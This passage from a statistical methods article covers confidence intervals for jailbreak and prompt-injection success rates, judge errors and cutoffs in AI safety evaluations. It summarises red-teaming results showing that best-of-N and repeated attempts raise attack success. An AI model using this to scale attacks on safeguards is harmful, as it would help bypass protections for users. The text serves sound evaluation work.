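Suppose one of a prompt's ten attempts succeeded. If the tester resamples those attempts, each draw misses the success with probability 0.9, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The prompt counts as a success in only 65% of resamples. This rises to 89% with two successes in ten and 97% with three. A prompt with no successes never gains one, so resampling attempts can only lower the number of prompts counted as successes.

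For example, suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 200 prompts. Forty prompts have exactly one success and the rest have none, so the any-of-10 rate is 20%. The choice of what to resample gives these results:

| What the tester resamples | Average resampled rate | Percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompts | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Attempts within each prompt | 13.0% | 10.0% to 16.0% |
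| Prompts, then attempts within each | 13.0% | 8.5% to 18.0% |

The last two intervals lie entirely below the observed rate. The hierarchical bootstrap in the last row only makes the interval somewhat too wide when the score is an average of all attempts, but it also shifts the interval too low when the score is an any-of-k rate.

Testing more prompts makes this worse, because the interval narrows around 13%. The basic interval, which reflects the last interval around 20%, runs from 22.0% to 31.5%. That is too high, because the observed rate had no bias to correct.

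Resampling attempts biases the all-of-k rate in the opposite direction, making attacks look more dependable than they are. For example, a prompt with nine successes in ten attempts has an observed all-of-10 result of 0, but 35% of its resamples contain only successes.

### Making more attempts than k

A tester who has made N attempts on a prompt may want the any-of-k rate for a smaller k. If c of the N attempts succeeded, the standard unbiased estimate is

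1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

Any k of the N attempts make up a test with k attempts. If c of the N attempts succeeded, then C(N − c, k) of the C(N, k) possible choices contain no success, so the formula 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k) gives the share with at least one. The attempts must be independent and N must be fixed in advance, so the tester can't stop at the first success.

The more obvious estimate, called the plug-in, puts the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts:

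1 − (1 − c/N)^k.

With one success in 16 attempts and k = 12, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts, and 455 of them omit the success. The unbiased estimate is therefore 75%, while the plug-in is 1 − (15/16)^12, or 54%. The plug-in is lower because it amounts to drawing the 12 attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once and the success is less likely to be included.

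For a prompt whose true success rate is exactly 1/16, the true any-of-12 rate is also 54%, so the plug-in may seem to be the better estimate. But a tester doesn't always see exactly one success:

| Successes in 16 attempts | Probability if p = 1/16 | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 75% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 99% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
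| Average over repeated tests | | 54% | 43% |

The unbiased estimate is erratic for a single prompt but correct on average, so its errors tend to cancel when a safety score averages over many prompts. The plug-in estimate would still be 11 points too low on average, however many such prompts the tester used.

To get an interval, the tester should compute the unbiased estimate once for each prompt, then resample the prompts while keeping each one's estimate fixed. Recomputing the estimate from resampled attempts brings the bias back. If one attempt in 16 succeeded, resampling those attempts is like testing a prompt with a 1/16 chance of success per attempt, so the recomputed estimates average 54% instead of 75%.

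Extra attempts per prompt don't always make the any-of-k rate more precise because, as with a plain average, they don't reduce the variation between prompts. In the population where 8% of prompts succeed three times out of four, five attempts are enough to find practically all of those prompts, so further attempts would hardly narrow the interval for the any-of-5 rate. If every prompt succeeded 6% of the time, all the variance would come from the attempts, so more of them would narrow the interval a lot.

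### Extrapolating to more attempts

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the unbiased estimate does not exist when k is larger than N. The plug-in formula still gives a number, but it is misleading. Suppose a prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. It would show no success in 100 attempts 90% of the time. The plug-in estimate and every resample would then give a zero chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 63%.

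Success rates for large k depend mostly on prompts that succeed very rarely. Prompts that succeed 25% and 75% of the time are both almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 attempts, so telling them apart doesn't help. The difference between a prompt that never succeeds and one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts matters much more, but it is very hard to measure.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 200 prompts, and 80 prompts have no successes. If those 80 can never succeed, the share of prompts with at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 60%. If each of the 80 instead succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, the share is about 85%. The tester can't tell these cases apart from the data, because even in the second case there is a 45% chance of no success in the 8,000 attempts on those prompts.

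To extrapolate, the tester therefore has to assume something about how success rates are distributed over prompts. One option is to assume a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the consequence for large k:

survival rate ≈ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α describes the shape of the distribution near zero. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts reduce the survival rate by a factor of ten. If α is 0.16, they reduce it by a factor of only 1.4, because many more prompts have success rates close to zero.

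A common alternative is to compute the any-of-k rate for each k up to N, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method because the points all come from the same data, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. They add that the true curve may become straight only at values of k larger than the tester measured. Kazdan and colleagues recommend fitting the Beta distribution directly to the success counts and making more attempts on the hardest prompts.

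### The SABER method

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Beta model to attack success rates. Its method, SABER, has three steps.

1. Make n attempts on each prompt and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely.
3. Multiply the measured survival rate at n attempts by (n/k)^α to predict the survival rate at k attempts.

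The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. It used 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from samples of 100 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in.

One of the combinations shows where the improvement comes from. Its plug-in estimate of the any-of-1,000 rate was 63.4%. The plug-in method gives a request with even one success in 100 attempts a rate of almost 100%, and a request with none a rate of zero. Its estimate is therefore practically the any-of-100 rate, with no extrapolation. This means the survival rate at 100 attempts, the share of requests with no success, was about 36.6%. With the fitted α of 0.16, the survival rate should fall to about 25% at 1,000 attempts, which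 gives an any-of-1,000 rate of about 75%, compared with a true rate of 75.2%.

The same data show that the most effective attack can depend on the number of attempts. Based on the fitted distributions, one attack method succeeds against GPT-4.1-mini 27% of the time on a single attempt, and a second method succeeds 15% of the time. The second method was ahead by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts its measured success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the first.

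These results are good evidence that the Beta model works for a tenfold extrapolation on these models, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. It failed in two and was marginal in one.
- SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points, so its errors tend to understate the risk.
- The experiment used one benchmark and two fairly weak models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. On a model that resists most attacks, most prompts would have no successes, and the fit would depend on a few that did.
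- Under the Beta model, every prompt eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share of prompts can never succeed, but a test with few attempts can't measure that share well.

Feng and colleagues also derive a confidence interval from the standard error of α. They treat the measured rate at n attempts as exact, but with 159 prompts and a rate of 63%, that rate alone has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points when the claim is about new prompts. They also assume that the Beta model is correct. Resampling whole prompts and refitting the model each time would account for the error in the measured rate, but the interval would still depend on the Beta model being correct.

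SABER can work with few attempts per prompt if there are enough prompts. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts.

### Attacker budgets in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI reports a survival curve in its card for GPT-6 Astra. Automated attackers converse with the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives unsafe assistance in none of them. OpenAI says Astra improved on earlier models, but it does not explain how it calculated the curve or how many attempts it made per request.

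Those details determine which interval is valid. If OpenAI made the same number of attempts on every request, the survival rate at that number is an average of zeros and ones, and resampling whole requests works. For smaller budgets, the unbiased estimate works if each conversation starts afresh. If the attacker learns from one conversation to the next, the order of the attempts matters, and the tester should count only successes within the first k attempts. Extrapolating to larger budgets is also unsafe then. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their method because it assumes that a prompt's success rate stays the same across attempts.

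The card also includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The test used 1,810 prompt injections, and the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure is consistent with a one-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, to 8.5%, if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest. With 100 attempts, the rate would rise to 45% in the first case but stay at 8.5% in the second. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which helps readers distinguish these possibilities.

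### Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts

Some published studies compare a one-attempt success rate with an any-of-k rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a competitor. The first figure counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, with a model choosing which response to submit to the judge. The second allowed one response per prompt. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Valid bootstrap intervals around the two rates would not reveal the problem, because each would correctly describe a different quantity.

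Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that study with 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 text-generation settings. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the success rates of many prompts and raised others slightly from practically zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt rate, but the any-of-49 rate rose because even a small chance of success adds up over 49 attempts.

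Repeating a request unchanged can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, which allowed about 50 tries per request, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a study that reports an any-of-k rate for a new attack should also report the rate for plain repetition with the same k.

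Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied a stricter standard that counts an attack only if it succeeds every time. They tested four attack methods on five open-weight models and had a judge model evaluate each result ten times. Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful", instead of one, reduced the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. One method's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

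The paper concludes that single-verdict rates are inflated, but the all-of-10 rate is a different quantity, not a corrected one-attempt rate. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being "harmful", the chance of ten in a row is only 35%. The drop between the two rates disappeared when the judge's randomness was removed, so the paper attributes it entirely to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that verdicts are unstable, but not how often an attack would fail if the attacker sent it again and the model wrote a new response.

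The sample may also have been small. Monteuuis and colleagues base their Wilson intervals on 5,000 pairs of prompts and random seeds, but elsewhere they describe ten prompts, which would make 50 pairs with five seeds each. Nearly all the percentages they report are even numbers, as they would be with 50 pairs. Whichever number is right, five runs of the same prompt are not independent observations, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

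## Does the interval include errors by the judge and the choice of cutoff?

An ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't include errors by the judge or the choice of cutoff. Resampling judged responses gives an interval for the rate at which the judge labels responses unsafe. If the judge makes mistakes, that rate differs from the true failure rate, and adding prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

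Suppose a judge flags 80 of 2,000 responses as unsafe, or 4%. It wrongly flags 3% of safe responses and correctly flags 90% of unsafe ones. The true failure rate is then about 1.1%, but the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 3% to 5%. With 20,000 responses and the same flagged rate, the interval would run from 3.7% to 4.3%.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Let p be the true failure rate, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of unsafe responses it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of safe responses it flags). Flagged responses come from both groups, so the flagged rate q is

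q = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the example this is (4% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 1.1%. About three quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms.

The two kinds of error cancel only when p equals f/(f + 1 − t), which is 23% here. A well-trained model will usually have a lower p, so the judge will make it look less safe than it is. If p is higher than 23%, the judge makes the model look safer than it is.

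Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if the judge's errors are independent and its false-alarm rate is f, the chance of at least one false alarm in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. If f is 3%, a model that never fails would appear to have an any-of-10 failure rate of 26% and an any-of-100 failure rate of 95%.

### Uncertainty about the judge

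Testers don't know f and t, so they estimate them from responses that people have also labelled. If the 3% estimate for f comes from three false alarms in 100 safe responses, its Wilson interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. If f is 1.0%, the corrected failure rate is 3.3%. If f is 4% or more, false alarms could explain every flag.

With n judged responses, m₀ human-labelled safe responses and m₁ human-labelled unsafe ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

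√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² t(1 − t)/m₁ ) / (t − f).

The uncertainty in t hardly matters when failures are rare, because its term is multiplied by p². The uncertainty in f has no such protection. With 100 human labels of each kind, the example gives:

| Judged responses | Standard error of the flagged rate | Standard error of the corrected rate | Share of the corrected rate's variance due to f |
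|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 60% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points | 94% |
| 20,000 | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 99% |

Reducing the last standard error to half a point would take about 1,700 human-labelled safe responses.

It may be better to ignore the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen responses instead. The standard error would then be about 0.75 points, much lower than with the correction. When failures are rare, the correction can be more precise than direct labelling only if f is smaller than the failure rate.

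People could also check every flagged response, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to correct for. In the example, they would read 80 responses and find about 21 that are really unsafe. Dividing 21/2,000 by t corrects for the missed failures and gives a failure rate of 1.2%, with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points.

### Evidence from disease surveys

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have had a disease when the blood test is imperfect. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) examines intervals for this estimate using an early COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California. The survey found 50 positive tests among 3,300 people. The test was positive for 2 of 401 blood samples from before the pandemic and for 103 of 122 samples from confirmed patients. From these counts,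 the formula gives a corrected rate of 1.2%.

DiCiccio and colleagues then simulated many surveys of the same size, with the observed rates as the true ones. These are some of the results for 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for the survey | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.1% | 89.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.0% | 89.5% |
| Standard-error | 0.3% to 2.2% | 90.4% |
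| Test inversion with a bootstrap | 0.0% to 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Projection | 0.1% to 2.8% | 100.0% |

The first three methods can understate the uncertainty in f, the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, a set of 401 samples contains no false positives 13% of the time. Every resample then has f at zero, and the interval is computed as if the test never produced false positives. Coverage fell sharply when the group used to estimate f was small or the survey's positive rate was low.

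For each possible disease rate, test inversion finds the values of q, f and t that best fit the data, simulates surveys with those values, and keeps the rate if the real survey's result is not extreme compared with the simulated ones. Its intervals were about as long as the standard-error intervals, but they included zero, so the survey could not rule out a very low infection rate.

Projection is easier to compute. It takes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of q, f and t at 98.3% confidence, which gives 95% for all three together. The interval's lower end for the corrected rate uses the lowest q with the highest f and t, and its upper end uses the highest q with the lowest f and t. The resulting interval is conservative and about 45% longer than the standard-error interval.

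The choice of interval method matters less when the disease is more common. In the simulations in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), most methods had adequate coverage when 10% of people had been infected. When 0.4% had been infected, only the paper's exact method and one modified bootstrap had adequate coverage. Many safety tests have failure rates closer to 0.4% than to 10%.

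### Intervals for language-model judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an adjusted standard-error interval for the corrected rate. The method adds about two flagged and two unflagged imaginary responses to the test data, and one of each kind to both human-labelled groups. It then applies the standard-error formula above and shifts the centre slightly. For 80 flags in 2,000 responses and 100 human labels of each kind, the interval is 0% to 4.4%, with the negative lower end replaced by zero.

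Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly graded 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. They used 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, and ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracy levels. The adjusted interval had close to 95% coverage throughout, while an interval around the raw score had almost no coverage except at a few accuracy levels where the judge's errors cancelled out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models, but the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 points.

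The human labels should not usually be split evenly. For a judge with few errors, Lee and colleagues derive the best ratio of safe to unsafe labels, which in this section's notation is approximately

((1 − q)/q) × √(f/(1 − t)).

In the example, this ratio is about 13 to 1, so with 200 labels the tester would use about 186 safe responses and 14 unsafe ones. This cuts the judge's contribution to the standard error by about a quarter.

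Even so, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same human labels directly in the test, though the strongest judges came closer.

### Resampling both datasets

A bootstrap can include the judge's errors if it resamples the human-labelled responses as well as the evaluation set.

1. Draw prompts with replacement from the evaluation set and compute q.
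2. Draw separately from the human-labelled safe responses and compute f, then from the human-labelled unsafe ones and compute t. Each response keeps both its human label and its judge label.
3. Compute (q − f)/(t − f).
4. Repeat, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With 200 prompts in the evaluation set, more than a quarter of the resampled rates in the example would be negative. Replacing them with zero doesn't harm a percentile interval, for the same reason that applying a pass mark doesn't.

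If people labelled a random sample of responses without fixing the number of safe and unsafe ones, the second step should resample from the whole labelled sample so that those numbers vary too. If that sample is part of the evaluation set, the bootstrap should instead draw prompts once and keep all of each prompt's labels with it.

This procedure has the same low coverage that DiCiccio and colleagues found. It performs worst when the human-labelled set contains few or no false alarms. In such cases, adding imaginary observations, as in Lee and colleagues' work or Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap, keeps f from being stuck at zero.

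*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) resamples test items and human-labelled items separately in this way. When comparing two models on the same items, Fiedler also keeps each item's pair of results together. Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small, because every error in q or f is divided by t − f, and recommends reporting t, f and t − f with intervals.

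### A judge's errors depend on the model

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the evaluation as in the human-labelled set. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had five experts label 600 responses to jailbreaks. Their preliminary results differ by model:

| Tested model | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
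| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | None to miss |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 95 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 of 80 | 29 of 92 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 65 | 40 of 163 |
| All four | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 74 of 260 (28.5%) |

For GPT-5.5, the judge flagged two responses, both false alarms, and missed every real failure. No correction can recover a failure rate from flags like these. The human labels were imperfect too. When reviewers rechecked the 74 missed responses without seeing the earlier labels, they confirmed 58 as unsafe and changed the other 16.

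The missed failures could also affect a score-level cutoff. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. If the judge misses 28.5% of successes evenly, a jailbreak that always works would be flagged only 71.5% of the time on average, which is below the cutoff. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks but don't think this changes the comparison between models.

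Using one set of error rates for two models can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in one judge's raw scores, and 33 points behind (with an interval of 19 to 49 points) after correcting both models with the same t and f. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and t − f for Gemma was only 0.09.

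Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = rate in the human-labelled set + λ × (flagged rate in the test − flagged rate in the human-labelled set).

The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. PPI++ found the right winner in biology but overstated its lead, which it estimated at 14.9 points. PPI++ also needs human labels for every model. Lee and colleagues add that estimators of this kind can be biased if failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test, which may happen when testers deliberately collect failures for people to label. The correction with t and f doesn't have this bias.

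A judge's errors also depend on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks with strings of nonsense characters may lead to more false alarms, because they can produce confused responses that judges mistake for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. One judge had already flagged all the responses, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. These cases were unusually hard, so the result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary responses.

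That paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really unsafe. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the failures the judge missed. Precision also depends on the failure rate, so a value measured on one test doesn't apply to tests with different failure rates. If a judge flags 3% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones, its precision is 26% when the failure rate is 1.1% and 77% when the failure rate is 10%.

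Adding more judges may not help. The paper found requests on which the judges almost all agreed with one another and disagreed with people.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

A tester without human labels can still check how much the score depends on the judge. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* for Garak, an open-source tool that runs attacks on language models. They ran 25 categories of attack three times on each of three models, which gave about 23,000 responses. They compared Garak's own evaluators, which mostly look for set phrases and patterns, with a judge based on Grok-4.1.

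Garak's evaluators and the Grok judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six, including 97% in one. Across those 22 categories, GPT-5.2, acting as a third judge, agreed with Garak's evaluators 72% of the time and with the Grok judge 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses.

The error bars that Erez and colleagues draw around the attack success rates show sensitivity to the judge rather than sampling noise. Each bar extends as far as the share of responses on which the Grok judge and GPT-5.2 disagree, which is up to 33 points. Two judges' success rates on the same responses can't differ by more than that share, and they differ by less when some disagreements cancel out.

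Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its scores. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, gave seven models that process images and text 15 versions of the same instruction to classify an input as safe or unsafe, using two benchmarks with 2,037 and 4,031 test inputs. The probability that a model assigned to "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of this variation came from paraphrases that asked for the same output format.

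A bootstrap that uses one wording leaves all of this out. Averaging the scores from several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them. In 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the 15-wording average gave better probabilities than the best single wording, by a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes. A tester who wants the interval to cover other reasonable wordings can also draw wordings at random from a representative list in each resample.

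### Cutoffs chosen from data

The running example's cutoff of 7 was fixed in advance. Published judges often come with fixed cutoffs too, such as the 0.25 used by one judge compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). But testers sometimes choose a cutoff to meet a target, such as flagging only 1% of safe responses.

A cutoff like this depends on a few extreme scores. With 1,000 safe responses, the tester would put it at the tenth-highest score. If the scores are continuous, the true false-positive rate at the j-th highest of m scores follows a Beta(j, m + 1 − j) distribution across repeated samples:

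| Safe responses used | Responses at or above the cutoff | True false-positive rate in 95% of repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

This also affects detection. Suppose safe and unsafe responses have bell-shaped score distributions two standard deviations apart. If the cutoff's actual false-positive rate were 1%, the judge would detect 37% of unsafe responses. With a cutoff based on 1,000 safe responses, the detection rate would typically be between 28% and 45%.

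If the reported score is "detection at a 1% false-positive rate", the tester should resample the safe responses, choose the cutoff again in every resample, and apply it to the resampled unsafe responses. Keeping the original cutoff would leave out the variation that comes from choosing it. Recomputing the cutoff works poorly when it is the highest score among the safe responses, because 63% of resamples contain that score and none can contain a higher one.

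The tester also needs to estimate the false-positive rate, f, on safe responses that were not used to choose the cutoff. The cutoff was chosen to make this rate 1% on the original responses, so if the tester recomputes the cutoff in every resample, the rate stays at about 1% and the interval treats f as known. Once the cutoff is final, the tester can measure f and t on new human-labelled responses and keep the cutoff fixed in the bootstrap.

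Those new responses should resemble the ones in the evaluation. Weng and colleagues chose cutoffs for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark's training data. The average false-positive rate was 5.4% to 6.0% on that benchmark's test data, depending on the scoring method, but 16.2% to 17.4% on the second benchmark. For the 15-wording average, the first benchmark's test data gave f = 6.0% and t = 29.7%. Correcting a flagged rate of 17.4% with those values would give a failure rate of 48%, even if every input was safe. Weng and colleagues note that their bootstrap intervals keep the chosen wordings and cutoffs fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing them.

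## Which methods stay valid when the ordinary bootstrap fails?

For most safety reports, the best replacement is a set of simultaneous intervals for the underlying failure rates. The tester then finds every value the maximum, gap or ranking can take when the rates lie within those intervals. This method stays valid when rates are tied and where the score jumps, and it needs no tuning. Smaller resamples or estimated slopes repair the bootstrap at an exact tie, but the resulting intervals can still miss the true value far too often when rates are nearly tied. Bayesian intervals have much the same problem as the bootstrap.

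Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts in each of five categories and finds 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 unsafe responses, so the highest observed rate is 8%. Five categories with a true rate of 6% each would typically give a similar spread of counts, so the true maximum could easily be 6%. The ordinary percentile interval for the maximum is 6.0% to 12.0%, which barely includes 6%.

### Smaller resamples

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m prompts from the n in each category, where m is much smaller than n. S is the observed score and R is a resampled score.

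1. Draw m of the n prompts in each category, with replacement, and compute R.
2. Repeat many times, and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of R − S. Call them a and b.
3. Multiply both by √(m/n), because sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts.
4. Report the interval from S − √(m/n) × b to S − √(m/n) × a.

Without the third step, the interval would describe a test with only m prompts.

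The method works because it makes the resampling noise large compared with the error in the observed rates. In the notation used earlier for kinks, the rescaled gap between R and S behaves like

g′(θ; √(m/n) Z + Z\*) − g′(θ; √(m/n) Z),

where Z is the luck of the original sample and Z\* is the resampling noise. If m equals n, Z has as much weight as Z\*. As m/n shrinks, Z drops out and leaves g′(θ; Z\*), which has the right distribution. But m also has to be large enough for the resampling noise to resemble a bell curve.

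These two requirements conflict. *The Numerical Bootstrap* (Hong and Li, 2020) shows that at a kink the best m is of order √n, which leaves an error of order n^(−1/4). Halving this error takes 16 times as many prompts. The result gives how m should grow with n, but not an exact m. With 200 prompts, √n is about 14, and at a failure rate of 6%, 42% of resamples of that size contain no failures.

In the example, the interval for the maximum depends noticeably on m:

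| Prompts drawn per category | Interval for the highest rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 2.6% to 8.2% |
| 50 | 3.0% to 9.0% |
| 200 (ordinary bootstrap, centred) | 4.0% to 10.0% |

Smaller resamples also fix the coin-flip problem at a pass mark, but only when the model's true rate is exactly at the mark. The share of resamples that pass then approaches one half as m/n shrinks, which matches the model's actual chance of passing. The pass/fail verdict needs no rescaling. A model whose true rate is two standard errors on the safe side of the mark passes about 98% of tests, but with m = 14 and n = 200, the typical share of resamples that pass is only 70%.

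For medians, the theory is more encouraging if the scores are continuous. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators*, prove that the resampled median's error, divided by its estimated standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution whenever m grows more slowly than n. Under slightly stronger conditions, the approximation error is of order 1/√m, and its leading part cancels in a two-sided interval. The theorem requires a mild limit on extreme values, which a judge's score between 0 and 1 always meets, and a positive, continuous density at the median. It doesn't cover whole-number harm scores because they have no density.

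### Why smaller resamples fail near a tie

In *The Limit of Finite Sample Size and a Problem with Subsampling*, Andrews and Guggenberger (2005) found that intervals from small resamples can have poor coverage near a kink, no matter how large the full sample is. Their analysis covers the m-out-of-n bootstrap and subsampling, which draws the small samples without replacement.

One of their examples estimates a mean that cannot be negative, replacing any negative average with zero. A tester who corrects a failure rate for a judge's false alarms also replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the true mean is 0.15 and the observations have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is then zero 7% of the time with 100 observations and 32% of the time with ten. Estimates from the small samples are therefore distributed as if the true mean were closer to zero than it is, so they give the wrong shape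 for the full sample's errors.

The same thing happens with a maximum. If m is very small, the five categories look tied in the resamples even when one has a real lead. The highest of five tied rates is nearly always too high, so the interval runs from 2.57 standard errors below the observed maximum to only 0.05 above it. But if one category really is ahead, the observed maximum is just that category's rate, which is more than 0.05 standard errors too low 48% of the time. Coverage falls to about 52%, and nearly all the misses make the worst category look safer than it is.

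Andrews and Guggenberger calculated similar failures for tests of one parameter when a second parameter may be near a boundary. Tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time could reject it about 50% of the time if one-sided, 52.5% if two-sided with equal tails, and 10% if symmetric. The published version, *Asymptotic Size and a Problem with Subsampling* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2009), reports distortions in some examples but not in others. *Hybrid and Size-Corrected Subsampling Methods* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2009) corrects the tests by combining subsampling with fixed critical values, or by adjusting the critical values, to get the right error rate in the worst case.

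### Estimating the slope

The bootstrap estimates the noise in the underlying rates correctly, even at a kink. It goes wrong when it converts that noise into noise in the score. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* therefore keeps the ordinary resamples and estimates the directional derivative separately. For the higher of two rates, the rule is:

- If the observed rates differ by more than a cutoff κ, treat the higher category as the clear leader and use only its resampling errors.
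- Otherwise, treat the categories as tied and use the larger of the two resampling errors each time.

The cutoff κ must shrink to zero as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. It is needed because observed rates are rarely exactly equal even when the true rates are, so the slope at the observed rates is usually the wrong one.

The rule extends to five categories by keeping every category within κ of the top. In the example, a κ of five percentage points keeps all five and gives an interval of 3.0% to 8.0%. A κ of half a percentage point keeps only the top category and gives 4.0% to 11.5%. The theory doesn't determine which κ to use for 200 prompts, but the upper end differs by 3.5 percentage points between these two values.

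Hong and Li (2018), in *The numerical delta method*, replace the rule with a calculation that works for any score with directional slopes. If θ̂ is the list of observed rates, θ\* the resampled rates and φ the score, each resample gives

[φ(θ̂ + ε√n(θ\* − θ̂)) − φ(θ̂)] / ε.

The percentiles of this quantity, divided by √n, replace the rescaled percentiles in the m-out-of-n interval. The step size ε must shrink to zero more slowly than 1/√n. Setting ε to 1/√n gives the ordinary bootstrap, and setting it to 1/√m corresponds to the m-out-of-n bootstrap.

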